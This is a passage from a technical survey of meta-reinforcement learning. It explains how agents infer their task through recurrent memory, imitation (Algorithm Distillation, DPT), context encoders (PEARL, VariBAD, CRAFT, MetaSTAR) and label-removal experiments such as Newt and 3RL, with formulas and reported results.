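The actor learns by imitating only the stored actions that the critic rates above the average for actions the current policy would take. How much better an action is doesn't affect its weight, so tasks with large rewards don't get extra weight here either.

To check that return scales were the cause, Grigsby and colleagues trained agents on five Procgen games, then multiplied the rewards of the easiest game by 100 and divided those of another by 10. Agents with the usual updates still learned the easy game but failed to improve on the other four. Agents with the classification-style updates lost much less performance. These updates also did far better on eight of ten Atari games with their original scores. They made little difference on a mixture of 27 POPGym tasks, where returns already lay between −1 and 1, which also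 fits the explanation that return scales were the cause.

These results show that one network can learn many tasks without labels at any stage. They show less about whether an agent can infer the task from dynamics, because many of the tasks look different from one another. Grigsby and colleagues note that an agent may be able to tell picking up an object from opening a door after one look at the table. In a set of 68 gridworld tasks with written instructions, the agent did better on its second attempt than on its first in only a few tasks.

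### Imitating a learner instead of maximising reward

Another line of work trains the memory by imitation. *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (Laskin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced Algorithm Distillation, in which an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm first learns many tasks separately. A transformer then learns from complete records of that training, from the first clumsy attempts to the final skilled ones, to predict each action from the history before it. The histories must span several episodes because a single episode doesn't show how the policy improves. On a new task, the transformer continues the pattern of improvement from one episode to the next, even though its weights are frozen. People call this in-context reinforcement learning, a term that also covers RL² and AMAGO.

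The difference in objective can affect how well agents perform in unfamiliar tasks. In one test with ten slot machines, the odd-numbered machines paid better in 95 per cent of training tasks, and the even-numbered ones in 95 per cent of test tasks. Algorithm Distillation and RL² both learned well under the training odds, but Algorithm Distillation performed better when they were reversed. A likely reason is that maximising reward trained RL² to favour the odd-numbered machines, which put it at a disadvantage in the test tasks, while the algorithm that Algorithm Distillation copied treats all machines alike.

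Ma, Zheng and Xiao (2026), in *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation*, argue that this kind of imitation involves task inference. If *x* is the history and *M* a possible task, the ideal imitator chooses action *a* with probability

π(a | x) = Σ P(M | x) P(a | x, M)

where the sum runs over tasks. It weighs what the original learner would do in each task by how probable that task is. But if *x* is the complete history and the original learner used nothing else, its next action does not depend on *M* once *x* is known, and the formula reduces to copying the learner. Inference matters more when the context has cut off the early history. The learner's actions then reflect things it discovered before the visible part begins, and the transformer has to work out which task would explain them.

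The Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT), introduced by Lee and colleagues in 2023, requires inference more directly. It is trained to predict the best action in a task from some experience of that task, with the best action supplied as the correct answer. A perfectly trained DPT chooses each action with the probability that it is the best one. If its belief in task B is 0.8, it takes the dry route 80 per cent of the time. This is equivalent to drawing a task at random from the belief and acting as if it were the true one, so even a perfect DPT would never take an action whose only benefit is information. Unlike RL² and Algorithm Distillation, DPT also requires the best actions to be known in every training task.

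Trained versions fall short of this ideal. In *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) tested DPT and two variants on slot-machine problems. A belief about fixed machines should not depend on the order of past results, but sorting the results by reward changed the action probabilities on average in every test. The output of a network redesigned to ignore order still changed when they altered individual rewards but kept each machine's total the same.

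Their other test used the fact that a correct belief should stay the same on average as new evidence arrives. On the slippery floor, a belief of 0.5 in B will rise to 0.8 with probability 0.25 and fall to 0.4 with probability 0.75, which averages 0.5. Chen and colleagues had the two variants simulate future actions and rewards, and found that the variants' action probabilities drifted systematically in nearly every case. One variant failed these tests even though it earned almost as much reward as a true Bayesian sampler, which shows that near-optimal reward doesn't prove a belief is correct. The failures may matter little in practice, because 5,000 samples per test make even small deviations easy to detect.

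The other main concern of recent work is the amount of training required. According to *N-Gram Induction Heads for In-Context RL* (2024), Algorithm Distillation can need thousands of separate training runs to produce the histories it learns from. The paper also warns that the ability to adapt from context can fade as training continues and the network stores solutions in its weights instead. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), a survey, identifies which training histories to use as the critical design choice.

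Ma and colleagues reduce the computation that long contexts require by bringing back a form of recurrence. When the context fills up, a second transformer compresses it into a small set of vectors of fixed size, and the agent continues with those and its most recent steps. They tested this on slot-machine tasks with meaningless steps inserted in the middle of each trial. An agent with an equally short context but no compression lost what it had learned and had to explore again. The compressed memory kept working when the interruption grew from the 50 steps used in training to 200, while an agent with a much longer context got considerably worse. Zhao, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Transformer Context Compression for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, study how far such compression can go. On one problem of estimating future reward, a context accurate to about 0.01 took 89 per cent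 less memory than the standard summary of the data.

### When rewards are rare and memory is unreadable

An agent trained only on reward has little to learn from if it rarely earns any. On the icy floor, slips would still distinguish the two tasks, but if the agent never completed a delivery, nothing would train its memory to record the slips.

Imitation avoids this because every step has an action to predict. AMAGO has a different remedy for problems where the agent receives an instruction but must discover the rest of its surroundings. Suppose the instruction is to fetch a key and then open a chest, and the agent fetches the key but wanders to a lamp. Training can replay the episode as if the instruction had been to fetch the key and go to the lamp, and add the reward for both. This relabeling gives the agent many more successes to learn from. It can change the goal of a recorded episode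 but not its dynamics, because the recorded transitions came from the floor the agent was actually on.

Alternatively, a separate objective can train the memory to predict the task or the next transitions. This provides a training signal even without reward, but it can compete with the main objective. When Beck and colleagues added such objectives to their recurrent agents on a small gridworld, every version received less reward than the agent trained on reward alone.

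An implicit memory is also hard to inspect. The hidden state of a recurrent network may be 256 numbers, none of which has to correspond to friction, mass or any other property of the task. If a robot falls, its engineers cannot tell from the hidden state alone whether its estimate of the floor's friction was wrong or the estimate was right and it chose a bad action. They can train a second network to extract a friction estimate from those numbers, or design the agent to produce an explicit estimate.

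## Context encoders that estimate the task explicitly

An agent can estimate its task explicitly with a context encoder, which turns recent transitions into *z*, a short vector that describes the task. The policy, π(a | s, z), then chooses an action from the current state and *z*. Engineers can interpret *z* more easily than a recurrent network's hidden state, provided they know what its numbers mean.

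The training signal determines which information about the task the encoder's output contains. Some designers train the encoder to match the true task information from a simulator, and others train it to reduce the agent's errors in predicting its return or next observations. When the training data are fixed, the encoder may learn to recognise something other than the task.

### Learning from the simulator's answers

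A simulator contains the exact mass and friction of everything in it. Yu, Tan and colleagues (2017), in *Preparing for the Unknown*, used these numbers to train two networks. The "universal policy" takes the state and the true physical parameters, written μ, and learns by ordinary reinforcement learning on many random values of μ. The other network estimates μ from the current state and the last three pairs of states and actions. Engineers call this online system identification, because the estimation happens while the robot is moving. If H is a short stretch of history and φ(H) is the network's estimate, training minimises the average over many simulated stretches of

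‖φ(H) − μ‖²

At test time, the network estimates μ from the latest history at every step, and the policy acts as if the estimate were correct.

At first, the combined system did much worse than the universal policy with the true parameters. Yu and colleagues had trained the estimator only on motion that the policy produced when given the correct μ. At test time, an early error in the estimate made the policy move in ways that were missing from the estimator's training data, which caused further errors. They fixed this by letting the policy act on the estimates during training, then retraining the estimator on the resulting motion with the true μ as the target. After a few rounds, the system performed almost as well as the policy with the true parameters.

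In one test, a simulated one-legged robot hopped along a track whose friction coefficient was 0.9 except on a ten-metre stretch. The system did about as well as a policy that received the true friction at every moment, and sometimes better. A policy that assumed 0.9 throughout did worse.

In another test, where a cart had to swing up a pole, the policy with estimated parameters clearly outperformed the same policy with the true ones on poles outside the training range. Training covered poles of 0.2 to 0.8 metres with attached masses of 0.1 to 1.0 kilograms, and the test went up to 1.4 metres and 1.9 kilograms. Yu and colleagues suggest that the estimator was in effect switching between familiar behaviours over time. More simply, its estimates may have stayed closer to the training range, so the policy received inputs like those it was trained on. The advantage can't have come from identifying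 the new poles more accurately, because the other policy had their exact values.

Squared error also has a drawback when the evidence is ambiguous. If a history fits friction of 0.3 and 0.9 equally well, the estimate with the lowest average squared error is 0.6, which may be wrong for both floors. The policy receives the same number whether the evidence strongly supports 0.6 or barely narrows down the friction at all. The universal policy always received the true parameters in training, so it had no incentive to learn to test the floor.

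Humplik and colleagues avoid this by training a belief network to output probabilities. Its target can be the task's index in the training set, the action that an expert trained only on that task would take, or a description of the task, such as the location of the goal. The loss is −log b(h | τ), where b(h | τ) is the probability the network gives to the correct answer *h* based on the history so far, τ.

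This loss trains the network towards the correct belief. On the slippery floor from earlier, 80 per cent of episodes that begin with a slip come from task B. If the network assigns B a probability of 0.8 after one slip, its average loss is 0.50 nats. If it outputs 0.95, the loss rises to 0.64, because it is penalised heavily in the 20 per cent of episodes that come from task A. The designers can therefore train the network without calculating the belief themselves, as long as they know which task each training episode came from.

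The policy also trains with this belief as an input, so it can learn to act differently when the belief is uncertain. Humplik and colleagues do not let the policy's errors change the belief network's weights. They report that their agents found the Bayes-optimal search strategy. Rapid motor adaptation, discussed below, uses a related two-step design on real walking robots.

### Learning from the critic's errors

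Rakelly, Zhou and colleagues (2019) introduced PEARL in *Efficient Off-Policy Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Context Variables*. Training only requires knowing which transitions came from the same task, and PEARL needs no physical parameters or task descriptions.

PEARL's encoder processes each transition (s, a, r, s′) separately and outputs a Gaussian distribution over *z*, whose mean is the estimate and whose variance is the uncertainty. It then multiplies these distributions together, which gives more weight to the more certain estimates. For example, if the encoder outputs mean 1.0 and variance 1 for one transition, and mean 2.0 and variance 0.25 for another, the product has mean 1.8 and variance 0.2. The order of the transitions doesn't affect the result, just as the order of slips and safe steps didn't affect the belief.

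Each extra Gaussian makes the product narrower, even when the guesses contradict each other. A correctly updated belief, by contrast, can become less certain after a surprise. For example, a safe step after a slip moves the belief in B from 0.8 back towards 0.5.

PEARL trains its encoder mainly through the critic. Leaving out the discount factor, the encoder's loss is

[Q(s, a, z) − (r + V(s′, z))]² + β KL(q(z | c) ‖ N(0, I))

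Q(s, a, z) is the critic's estimate of the return after taking action *a* in state *s*. The expression r + V(s′, z) is a better-informed estimate because it includes the reward that followed. If the critic can't predict returns without knowing the task, the encoder can reduce the error by putting information about the task into *z*. In the second term, q(z | c) is the encoder's distribution over *z* given the transitions *c*, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. This term penalizes the encoder for storing information about the transitions in *z* by pulling the distribution towards a standard Gaussian. The weight β sets the strength of this penalty.

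At test time, PEARL acts on a random draw from its belief, the approximate method described earlier. It first draws *z* from the standard Gaussian and keeps it for a whole episode. It then updates its distribution over *z* with the new transitions and draws again. When Rakelly and colleagues replaced the distribution with a single best guess, the agent could not solve a navigation problem that gave a reward only near a hidden goal. Without random draws of *z*, it had no way to commit to one possible goal for a whole episode and then try another.

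PEARL needed 20 to 100 times less training experience than earlier methods on six families of simulated robot tasks. Tasks in five of the families differed in the direction, speed or location that earned reward, while the sixth used a walking robot with random physical parameters.

Part of the saving came from reusing old experience to train the actor and critic. But when Rakelly and colleagues also gave the encoder transitions from the entire store of past experience, performance dropped significantly, so they restricted it to recent ones. This may be because old transitions came from policies that behaved differently from the one the agent uses at test time. The mismatch is much more serious when all the data are old.

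### Predicting the rest of the episode

Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues (2019), in *VariBAD*, trained an encoder by prediction instead. A recurrent network reads the history up to step *t* and outputs a Gaussian distribution over *z*, written qₜ(z). A second network, the decoder, receives a *z* drawn from that distribution and tries to predict every transition and reward in the whole trial, including those that come after step *t*. The full objective, which training maximises, is

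L = E[ J + λ Σₜ ELBOₜ ]

ELBOₜ = E[ log p(τ | z) ] − KL( qₜ(z) ‖ qₜ₋₁(z) )

J is the expected return, so this term trains the policy to earn reward. The weight λ sets how much prediction counts relative to reward. Calculating the exact probability of the observed trial would require averaging over every possible *z*, which takes too much computation. Training instead raises the evidence lower bound (ELBO), which is never larger than the logarithm of that probability. The sum over *t* trains the encoder on histories of every length.

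The term log p(τ | z) measures how well the decoder predicts the whole trial, τ. It splits into one part for each event:

log p(τ | z) = log p(s₀ | z) + Σᵢ [ log p(sᵢ₊₁ | sᵢ, aᵢ, z) + log p(rᵢ₊₁ | sᵢ, aᵢ, sᵢ₊₁, z) ]

The decoder receives the actions but doesn't have to predict them. Zintgraf and colleagues point out that the policy is not part of the task, so a model of the task can predict a trajectory only if it is given the agent's actions.

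In the slippery-floor example, good predictions require recognising the task. Suppose *z* could only mean "A" or "B", and the true task is B. A decoder that receives "B" gives each step a log probability 0.311 nats higher, on average, than a decoder that receives "A", or about 31 nats over 100 steps. If the true task is A, wrongly receiving "B" lowers the log probability by an average of 0.226 nats per step, so an encoder shouldn't commit to either task before it has evidence.

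The KL term penalizes the difference between the new distribution and the one from the previous step. Before the first step, the distribution is a standard Gaussian. Moving from even odds to near certainty adds a penalty of about 0.69 nats, far less than the 31 nats it can gain through better prediction. A change that doesn't improve prediction still incurs the penalty, so training discourages the encoder from changing its estimate until the evidence justifies it.

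The policy receives the mean and variance of qₜ(z), so it can respond to uncertainty about the task. In principle, it can learn to take actions solely to gain information, which PEARL can miss because it acts on one random sample. At test time, the encoder updates qₜ(z) at every step and the policy acts on it. No weights change, and the agent no longer needs the decoder.

In one test, VariBAD searched a grid of 25 cells for a hidden goal, with 15 steps per episode. It moved systematically through the cells that might hold the goal, and its decoder's predicted chance of reward fell to zero for cells it had already visited. VariBAD matched an agent that knew the goal from the third episode onward. The Bayes-optimal strategy matched that agent from the second episode, and exact posterior sampling, which guesses a possible goal at random and heads for it, needed six episodes. On four families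 of simulated robot tasks, only VariBAD and RL², the recurrent agent from 2016, adapted within the first episode. PEARL began to do well in its third.

Without its decoder and prediction loss, VariBAD is essentially the same as RL². Zintgraf and colleagues found that they usually didn't need to train the encoder to maximize reward as well, and skipping this made training much faster. *Exploration in Approximate Hyper-State Space for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which builds on VariBAD, also skips it.

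PEARL trains its encoder on the critic's errors, while VariBAD trains its encoder to predict states and rewards. If two floors have slip rates of 0.10 and 0.12, distinguishing them can improve VariBAD's predictions even when the same route is best on both. It can reduce the critic's loss in PEARL only if the two floors lead to different returns. Rakelly and colleagues found that training PEARL's encoder on the critic's errors worked better than training it to reconstruct states and rewards. However, the extra detail in a predictive encoder could be useful if the agent later receives a new goal on the same floor.

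Zintgraf and colleagues expected VariBAD to have trouble with tasks outside the training distribution because the encoder would update its belief incorrectly, and even if it did produce an unfamiliar belief, the policy would be unable to act on it properly. They suggest keeping the decoder at test time, since unusually poor predictions could reveal that the task is unfamiliar. This would show that the agent's estimate is unreliable, but not what the agent should do. GLiBRL, covered with the scores on held-out tasks, replaces the approximate update with an exact one for a simpler type of model.

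### Predicting only the dynamics

An encoder can also learn from transitions alone. In the context-aware dynamics model that Kimin Lee and colleagues introduced in 2020, an encoder turns a short history of states and actions into *z*, and a second network uses *z* to predict the next state from the current state and action. The same *z* has to work for several future transitions, and a third network uses it to predict backwards, from a state to the one before. For a stretch of future steps *i*, the loss is

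Σᵢ [ −log f(sᵢ₊₁ | sᵢ, aᵢ, z) − β log g(sᵢ | sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ, z) ]

where *f* predicts forwards, *g* predicts backwards and β weights the backward part. At test time, the agent recomputes *z* as it moves and uses *f* to plan. It simulates many possible sequences of actions, carries out the first action of the best one, and then plans again. A separately trained policy can also take *z* as an input.

Of the encoders described here, this one comes closest to inferring the task from dynamics alone, because its loss doesn't include reward. It therefore can't distinguish tasks that differ only in their goals, and its planner must be given the reward function.

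Short-range prediction can be a weak training signal. Suppose a difference in friction changes a robot's acceleration by 0.1 metres per second squared, and each step lasts a twentieth of a second. The robot's position differs by only about an eighth of a millimetre after one step, so ignoring the difference barely increases a network's prediction error, but the gap grows to five centimetres after a full second. Nakhaei, Scannell and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning*, therefore feed each prediction into the next, so that errors from a poor *z* build up over several steps.

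### Leaving out the actions

Most context encoders read actions along with states and rewards. *Context Representation via Action-Free Transformer Encoder-Decoder for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Soufi Enavati, Honari and Najjaran, 2025) leaves out the actions. Its encoder, CRAFT, processes the sequences of states and rewards with separate attention networks, then combines the results into a Gaussian distribution over a five-dimensional vector *z*. The main version is trained to predict rewards, with a KL term that pulls this distribution towards a standard Gaussian. At test time the policy acts on the current state and the distribution, as in VariBAD.

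Soufi Enavati and colleagues argue that an encoder that reads actions can tie its estimate to how a particular policy behaves. They say that without actions, the estimate describes the environment instead. An action-free encoder could also learn from recordings without actions, such as human demonstrations.

The difficulty is that a task's dynamics specify the next state for a given action. Without the action, the encoder sees only how often each next state follows the current one:

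P(s′ | s) = Σₐ π(a | s) P(s′ | s, a)

The policy, π, is still on the right-hand side, so leaving actions out of the input doesn't remove the policy's influence and can make it harder to detect. Suppose a robot pushes a box and it accelerates at 2 metres per second squared. Ignoring friction, this could be a 2-kilogram box under a force of 4 newtons or a 4-kilogram box under 8 newtons. An encoder can infer the mass if the force is part of its input. Otherwise, its estimate has to rely on how hard this policy usually pushes, which makes the estimate unreliable if the policy changes.

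A skilled policy makes this worse. If it pushes heavier boxes harder so that every box moves the same way, the states become identical across tasks, and the only evidence about mass is in the forces.

Soufi Enavati and colleagues state that CRAFT relies on an assumption that, after a long enough history, past states predict the next state and reward about as well as they would with the action included. They consider this reasonable for Meta-World, where actions are high-level commands that a reliable controller carries out and reward depends mostly on the outcome. The assumption is much less reasonable for a robot that has to discover a hidden mass.

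CRAFT was tested on ML10, a version of Meta-World with ten training skills and five different test skills. On the training skills, CRAFT succeeded 69 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for VariBAD and 66 per cent for SDVT, an extension of VariBAD that also trains its policy on made-up task estimates. On the test skills, CRAFT succeeded 19 per cent of the time, VariBAD 10 per cent and SDVT 24 per cent.

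Almost all of CRAFT's successes on unseen skills came from opening a drawer, closing a door and sweeping an object into a target. Its training skills included closing a drawer, opening a door and sweeping. It succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time on the other two test skills, placing an object on a shelf and pulling a lever.

These results show that an encoder can do well on ML10 without seeing actions, but not that removing actions helped. CRAFT also replaced VariBAD's recurrent network with a transformer, and the reported comparisons don't include the same transformer with actions added. The best version of CRAFT predicted rewards but not next states. When another version had to predict both, its success rate fell to 58 per cent on training skills and 18 per cent on unseen ones. Soufi Enavati and colleagues attribute the drop to a mismatch between the network that predicted states,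 which received actions, and the encoder, which didn't.

### When the encoder recognises the policy

Collecting new experience on a robot can be slow or dangerous, so some designers train only on recordings, which is called offline meta-reinforcement learning. Each task usually has one fixed dataset, which a separate agent recorded as it learned that task. An encoder can then succeed in training by recognising which agent made a recording.

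In the icy shortcut example, suppose the agent that recorded task A took the shortcut on 90 per cent of its trips, because it earns a high reward there, and the agent that recorded task B took it on only 10 per cent. An encoder that learns to tell the two datasets apart will treat a single trip on the dry route as evidence for B, at odds of 9 to 1, even though that route is identical in both tasks. A safe crossing of the ice is real evidence for A, but it multiplies the odds of A by only 1.5.

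The belief update for these recordings has an extra factor:

b′(m) ∝ b(m) πₘ(a | s) Pₘ(s′ | s, a)

Here πₘ(a | s) is the probability that the agent recording task *m* would choose action *a*, and ∝ means the results must still be divided by their sum. In the original update, this factor dropped out because the agent chose its actions without knowing the task. Humplik and colleagues use the same fact to justify training their belief network on data from older policies. In the fixed datasets, however, each recording agent had adapted to its own task, so its choices reveal which task it was in.

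The encoder's estimates are correct for the recordings but become wrong when a new agent with different habits collects the transitions. If the new agent is in task A and happens to start with the dry route, the encoder indicates task B, so the policy stays on the dry route. After a second trip, the encoder's estimated odds of B are 81 to 1, and the agent never tries the ice.

Li, Vuong and colleagues (2020) identified this problem in *Multi-task Batch Reinforcement Learning with Metric Learning*, using a navigation example. An agent starts at the origin and has to reach one of two goals. The training recordings for the two goals cover separate parts of the map. Only the rewards define the task, but an encoder can identify the task in every training recording from the locations and ignore the rewards. At test time, the agent has to reach goal 1 and begins by moving at random. If its path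 overlaps more with the recordings for goal 2, the encoder identifies the task as goal 2, and the agent goes to the wrong place.

The same thing seemed to happen with simulated robots that had to run in a particular direction. Li and colleagues first trained a good policy for each direction from its own dataset, then trained one network with a context encoder to imitate all of them. The training error became small, but the combined policy did poorly even on the training tasks and often made the robots run in the wrong direction.

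They explain why the problem had rarely come up before. In Atari, each game looks different, so recognising the game from its images works well. In ordinary online training, an agent that misidentifies its task goes to the wrong places and records what happens there, so the tasks' datasets gradually overlap, which cannot happen when the datasets are fixed.

### Making the outcomes matter

Li and colleagues address this by creating examples in which the states and actions no longer reveal the task. For each task, they train a model to predict its rewards. They then take a recording from task *j* and replace its rewards with the ones the model predicts for task *i*. The original recording, cⱼ, and the altered one, cⱼ→ᵢ, differ only in their rewards.

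They train the encoder with a triplet loss, which compares three recordings at a time:

max(0, d(cⱼ→ᵢ, cᵢ) − d(cⱼ→ᵢ, cⱼ) + margin)

Here *d* is the KL divergence between the encoder's estimates for two recordings. The loss is zero only when the altered recording cⱼ→ᵢ is closer, by at least the margin, to the real recording from task *i* than to the original recording cⱼ from task *j*. An encoder that ignores rewards gives cⱼ→ᵢ and cⱼ the same estimate, so it can't meet this condition.

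The full method outperformed the two main comparison methods on all six families of tasks. In five of these, the tasks differed in their rewards. In the sixth, a walking robot had different physical parameters in each task, and the full method did no better than a version without the relabelling and triplet loss. One likely reason is that the robot had to walk forwards in every task, so the recordings probably looked more alike and gave the encoder fewer shortcuts for identifying the task.

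This makes the study weak evidence about tasks that differ in dynamics. The problem could still arise in such tasks, as the icy shortcut shows. It could also arise if a recording agent learned to swing heavy bats harder than light ones. To apply the same remedy, the designers would have to predict both the reward and the next state that another task would have produced.

A more recent line of work describes the goal in terms of mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing tells you about another. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Invariant Task Representation Learning with Transformer-based World Models*, take this description from UNICORN, a method from 2024. It divides each recording into a behaviour part, X_b, containing states and actions, and a task part, X_t, containing rewards and next states. If M is the true task, then

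I(z; X_t | X_b) ≤ I(z; M) ≤ I(z; X_t | X_b) + I(z; X_b)

I(z; X_t | X_b) measures how much information *z* adds about outcomes once the states and actions are known. I(z; X_b) measures how much information *z* contains about which states and actions were recorded. A good encoder makes the first large and the second small. On the icy floor, an encoder that records only the agent's route has I(z; X_t | X_b) = 0, because someone who already knows the route learns nothing more about slips from *z*.

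Qian and colleagues' method, MetaSTAR, trains a transformer to predict what comes next from the history of states, actions and rewards. The same transformer produces the task estimate *z*, and another loss makes estimates from the same task more similar and estimates from different tasks less similar. The policy is trained on model-generated continuations of the recordings, with a penalty for actions that the data do not support.

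Each agent recorded only one task, so the loss that separates tasks can't distinguish differences between tasks from differences between the agents that recorded them. It is also the only loss applied directly to *z*, since the prediction loss affects *z* only through the transformer they share. Still, removing the prediction loss made performance worse in most of the reported tests, so it does seem to help.

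Qian and colleagues also prove a bound on how much *z* can depend on which policy collected the data. If the prediction error is at most ε, then two policies in the same task produce distributions of *z* that differ by less than √(2ε), on a scale where 1 means completely different. But their training stops rewarding lower error once the error reaches 1, where the bound is 1.41. Since the difference can't exceed 1, the bound is informative only if the error falls below 0.5.

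Qian and colleagues tested each method offline, where the encoder received existing recordings of another agent on the new task, and online, where the agent had to collect its own data. If an encoder relies on how the recorded agent behaved, its score should drop in the online test. The table gives average returns, offline then online, for MetaSTAR and two earlier methods, FOCAL and UNICORN. FOCAL trains its encoder only to separate tasks, while UNICORN also trains its encoder to predict one step ahead.

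| What differs between tasks | FOCAL | UNICORN | MetaSTAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running direction of a four-legged robot | 194 → 115 | 210 → 140 | 236 → 230 |
| Hidden goal, with reward only near it | 28 → 5 | 40 → 6 | 42 → 21 |
| Physical parameters of a hopping robot | 253 → 245 | 296 → 289 | 276 → 279 |
| Physical parameters of a walking robot | 116 → 84 | 103 → 117 | 140 → 139 |

In the running task, the two earlier methods lost a third or more of their return when they had to collect their own data, while MetaSTAR lost almost none. We would expect this if MetaSTAR relied less on the recording agents' behavior. The hidden-goal result is harder to interpret because some of the drop probably reflects poor exploration. An agent that hasn't found the goal has received no reward, so even a perfect encoder couldn't identify the task.

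Most scores barely changed for the robots with different physical parameters. FOCAL's drop on the walking robot is the exception, but its online score varied a lot across only three training runs. These results, together with Li and colleagues' result on their walking robot, suggest that relying on the recording agent's habits has mostly been a problem when tasks differ in their goals. In the benchmarks that vary the physics, the robot always has to move forwards, so the recording agents may have behaved too similarly for the problem to appear.

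Although MetaSTAR reduces this dependence on the recording agent, it still performed much worse outside the training range. When Qian and colleagues tested the four-legged robot on new directions, MetaSTAR's return in its final episode was 269 for directions inside the range and 59 for those outside it. The four earlier methods they tested scored about zero or below outside the range.

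## Experiments that remove the task label

The simplest way to find out how much an agent depends on its task label is to train it once with the label and once without, then compare the scores. If the score is much lower without the label, the agent failed to recover the missing information. If the score is only slightly lower, the agent may have inferred the task from its experience. But it may also have recognised the task from a single observation, or one behaviour may have worked well enough in several tasks that it never needed to know which one it faced.

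### Newt on 200 control tasks

Hansen and colleagues made this comparison in November 2025 with Newt, an agent they trained on 200 control tasks, and presented the work at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. The tasks come from ten collections, or domains, that include robot arms, walking robots, mazes and Atari games. One agent with 20 million weights learns all of the tasks over 100 million steps of practice, or about 500,000 per task, with 10 to 40 demonstrations of each.

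Newt's label is a written instruction that describes the robot's body and the goal, such as a two-dimensional walker with six controllable joints that has to run forward as fast as possible. A pretrained language model turns the instruction into 512 numbers, and Newt combines these with the 128 numbers of its state observation to compute a compact internal state. Other networks predict how an action would change the internal state, what reward would follow and how much return to expect later. Newt uses these predictions to plan three steps ahead each time it chooses an action.

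Without the instructions, Newt's average score fell from 0.438 to 0.371, about 85 per cent of its score with them. Each task contributes a success rate or a rescaled return between 0 and 1 to this average. The unlabelled agent's training loss was also generally higher, which makes sense because it had to predict rewards without being told what the task rewarded.

Hansen and colleagues found that plain task indices worked as well as instructions on the training tasks, so the wording of the instructions seems to have added little there beyond identifying the task. It may matter more on unseen tasks.

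The instructions helped most in domains where observations alone do not distinguish the tasks, such as RoboDesk. There, a robot arm at a desk may have to open a drawer, push a button or put a block in a bin. The observation always lists the positions and velocities of the robot and the same objects, so it doesn't show which object the arm should move. Remembering past transitions would not help either, because the robot and desk are the same in every task. Without an instruction, the agent would need to remember which of its actions had earned reward.

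However, RoboDesk can account for only a small part of the overall loss. The table gives each domain's size, the number of values in its state observations, and Newt's score with instructions.

| Domain | Tasks | Numbers in the observation | Score with instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMControl | 21 | 3 to 78 | 0.50 |
| DMControl Extended | 16 | 3 to 19 | 0.37 |
| Meta-World | 49 | 39 | 0.50 |
| ManiSkill3 | 36 | 10 to 42 | 0.69 |
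| MuJoCo | 6 | 4 to 105 | 0.20 |
| MiniArcade | 19 | 4 to 44 | 0.44 |
| Box2D | 8 | 8 to 24 | 0.33 |
| RoboDesk | 6 | 73 | 0.38 |
| OGBench | 12 | 9 to 42 | 0.30 |
| Atari | 27 | 128 | 0.13 |

RoboDesk has only six of the 200 tasks. Even if the unlabelled agent had failed all six, the overall average would have fallen by only about 0.011, a sixth of the actual drop of 0.067. Most of the loss must have come from other domains that contain tasks with matching observations. For example, the same two-legged walker has to run forward in a DMControl task and backward in a DMControl Extended task. An agent that can't tell the two tasks apart can do well in only one of them.

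### Why most of the score survived

The table also suggests why removing the instructions did not reduce performance more. Newt always receives 128 numbers, so a task with a shorter observation leaves some unused. A Meta-World task fills 39 and a RoboDesk task fills 73, which lets a network recognise the domain immediately. Each MuJoCo task has its own observation layout, which can identify the task itself. The Atari observation is the contents of the game's memory, and different games store different things there. In OGBench, Hansen and colleagues added information such as the goal's position to the observation, so the agent can see where to go without an instruction.

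These are all static cues, and Newt could hardly have used much else because it has no recurrent memory. All its trained parts are feedforward networks, and it computes its internal state from the current observation alone. Its planner starts from the previous plan, but that plan contains only intended actions, not their effects. Without an instruction, Newt therefore can't identify its task by pushing an object and comparing the force it applied with the resulting movement.

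The remaining 0.371 probably reflects how recognisable the tasks are and how often one behaviour suits several of them. It is very weak evidence that the agent inferred its task from dynamics. A single observation can contain some evidence about dynamics, though, as when an agent's position reveals which way a hidden wind has been blowing.

### A recurrent agent that beat labelled agents

The Newt experiment does not show how much an agent with memory could have recovered. An older Meta-World study, *Task-Agnostic Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Caccia, Mueller and colleagues, 2022), tested memory directly. Its scores are dated, but it found, surprisingly, that a recurrent agent without task labels outperformed agents that received them.

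Caccia and colleagues trained agents on tasks one after another, and the agents had to remain good at the earlier ones. The recurrent agent, 3RL, replays stored experience from earlier tasks while it learns a new one. A small recurrent network reads the last 15 steps of states, actions and rewards and passes a summary to the actor and critic. The researchers compared 3RL with agents that used the same learning algorithm and kind of replay but had no recurrent network. One received a task index as an extra input, another had a separate output head for each task, and a third had neither memory nor a label.

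Caccia and colleagues tested the methods on two sequences of tasks, one with 10 tasks and a million steps of practice on each, and the other with 20 tasks and half a million steps on each. They ran each method eight times. 3RL had the highest average success on both sequences. On the longer one, it also matched a recurrent agent that had trained on all 20 tasks together, whereas learning the tasks in sequence greatly reduced the other methods' success.

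Better task inference cannot explain why 3RL outperformed the labelled agents, because a task index identifies the task perfectly from the first step, while 3RL has to gather evidence first. Either 3RL's memory helped in some other way, or the labelled agents made poor use of their labels.

Caccia and colleagues tested several explanations. When they trained a separate agent on each task, the recurrent network lowered performance by 8.2 per cent on average, so it did not simply make each task easier to learn. Larger networks did not improve the results, so extra capacity was not the reason. Combining the recurrent network with a separate head for each task did not help either.

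Caccia and colleagues favour an explanation based on conflicting gradients. During training, the gradient specifies how to change each weight to reduce the error. If one task requires raising a weight and another requires lowering it, the two changes partly cancel. They measured this conflict by how much the gradients varied within each batch of training data. Across the Meta-World runs, success had a correlation of −0.75 with this conflict and −0.81 with how much the critic's estimates fluctuated during training. The recurrent agents had less conflict and steadier estimates.

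Memory could reduce conflict between tasks by capturing what they have in common. To open or close a door, a robot first grips the handle, then pulls to open it or pushes to close it. A recurrent network could give the policy similar inputs in both tasks while the robot reaches for the handle, and different inputs afterwards. A task index stays the same throughout the episode and doesn't indicate that the tasks are related.

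In support of this idea, Caccia and colleagues plotted the recurrent network's summaries over one episode of each task. If the network only identified the task, its summary should settle once it had enough evidence. Instead, the summaries kept changing, which suggests they also tracked what was happening within the task. On some tasks, 3RL also learned faster than separate agents that started from scratch, even though it spent much of its training replaying old tasks.

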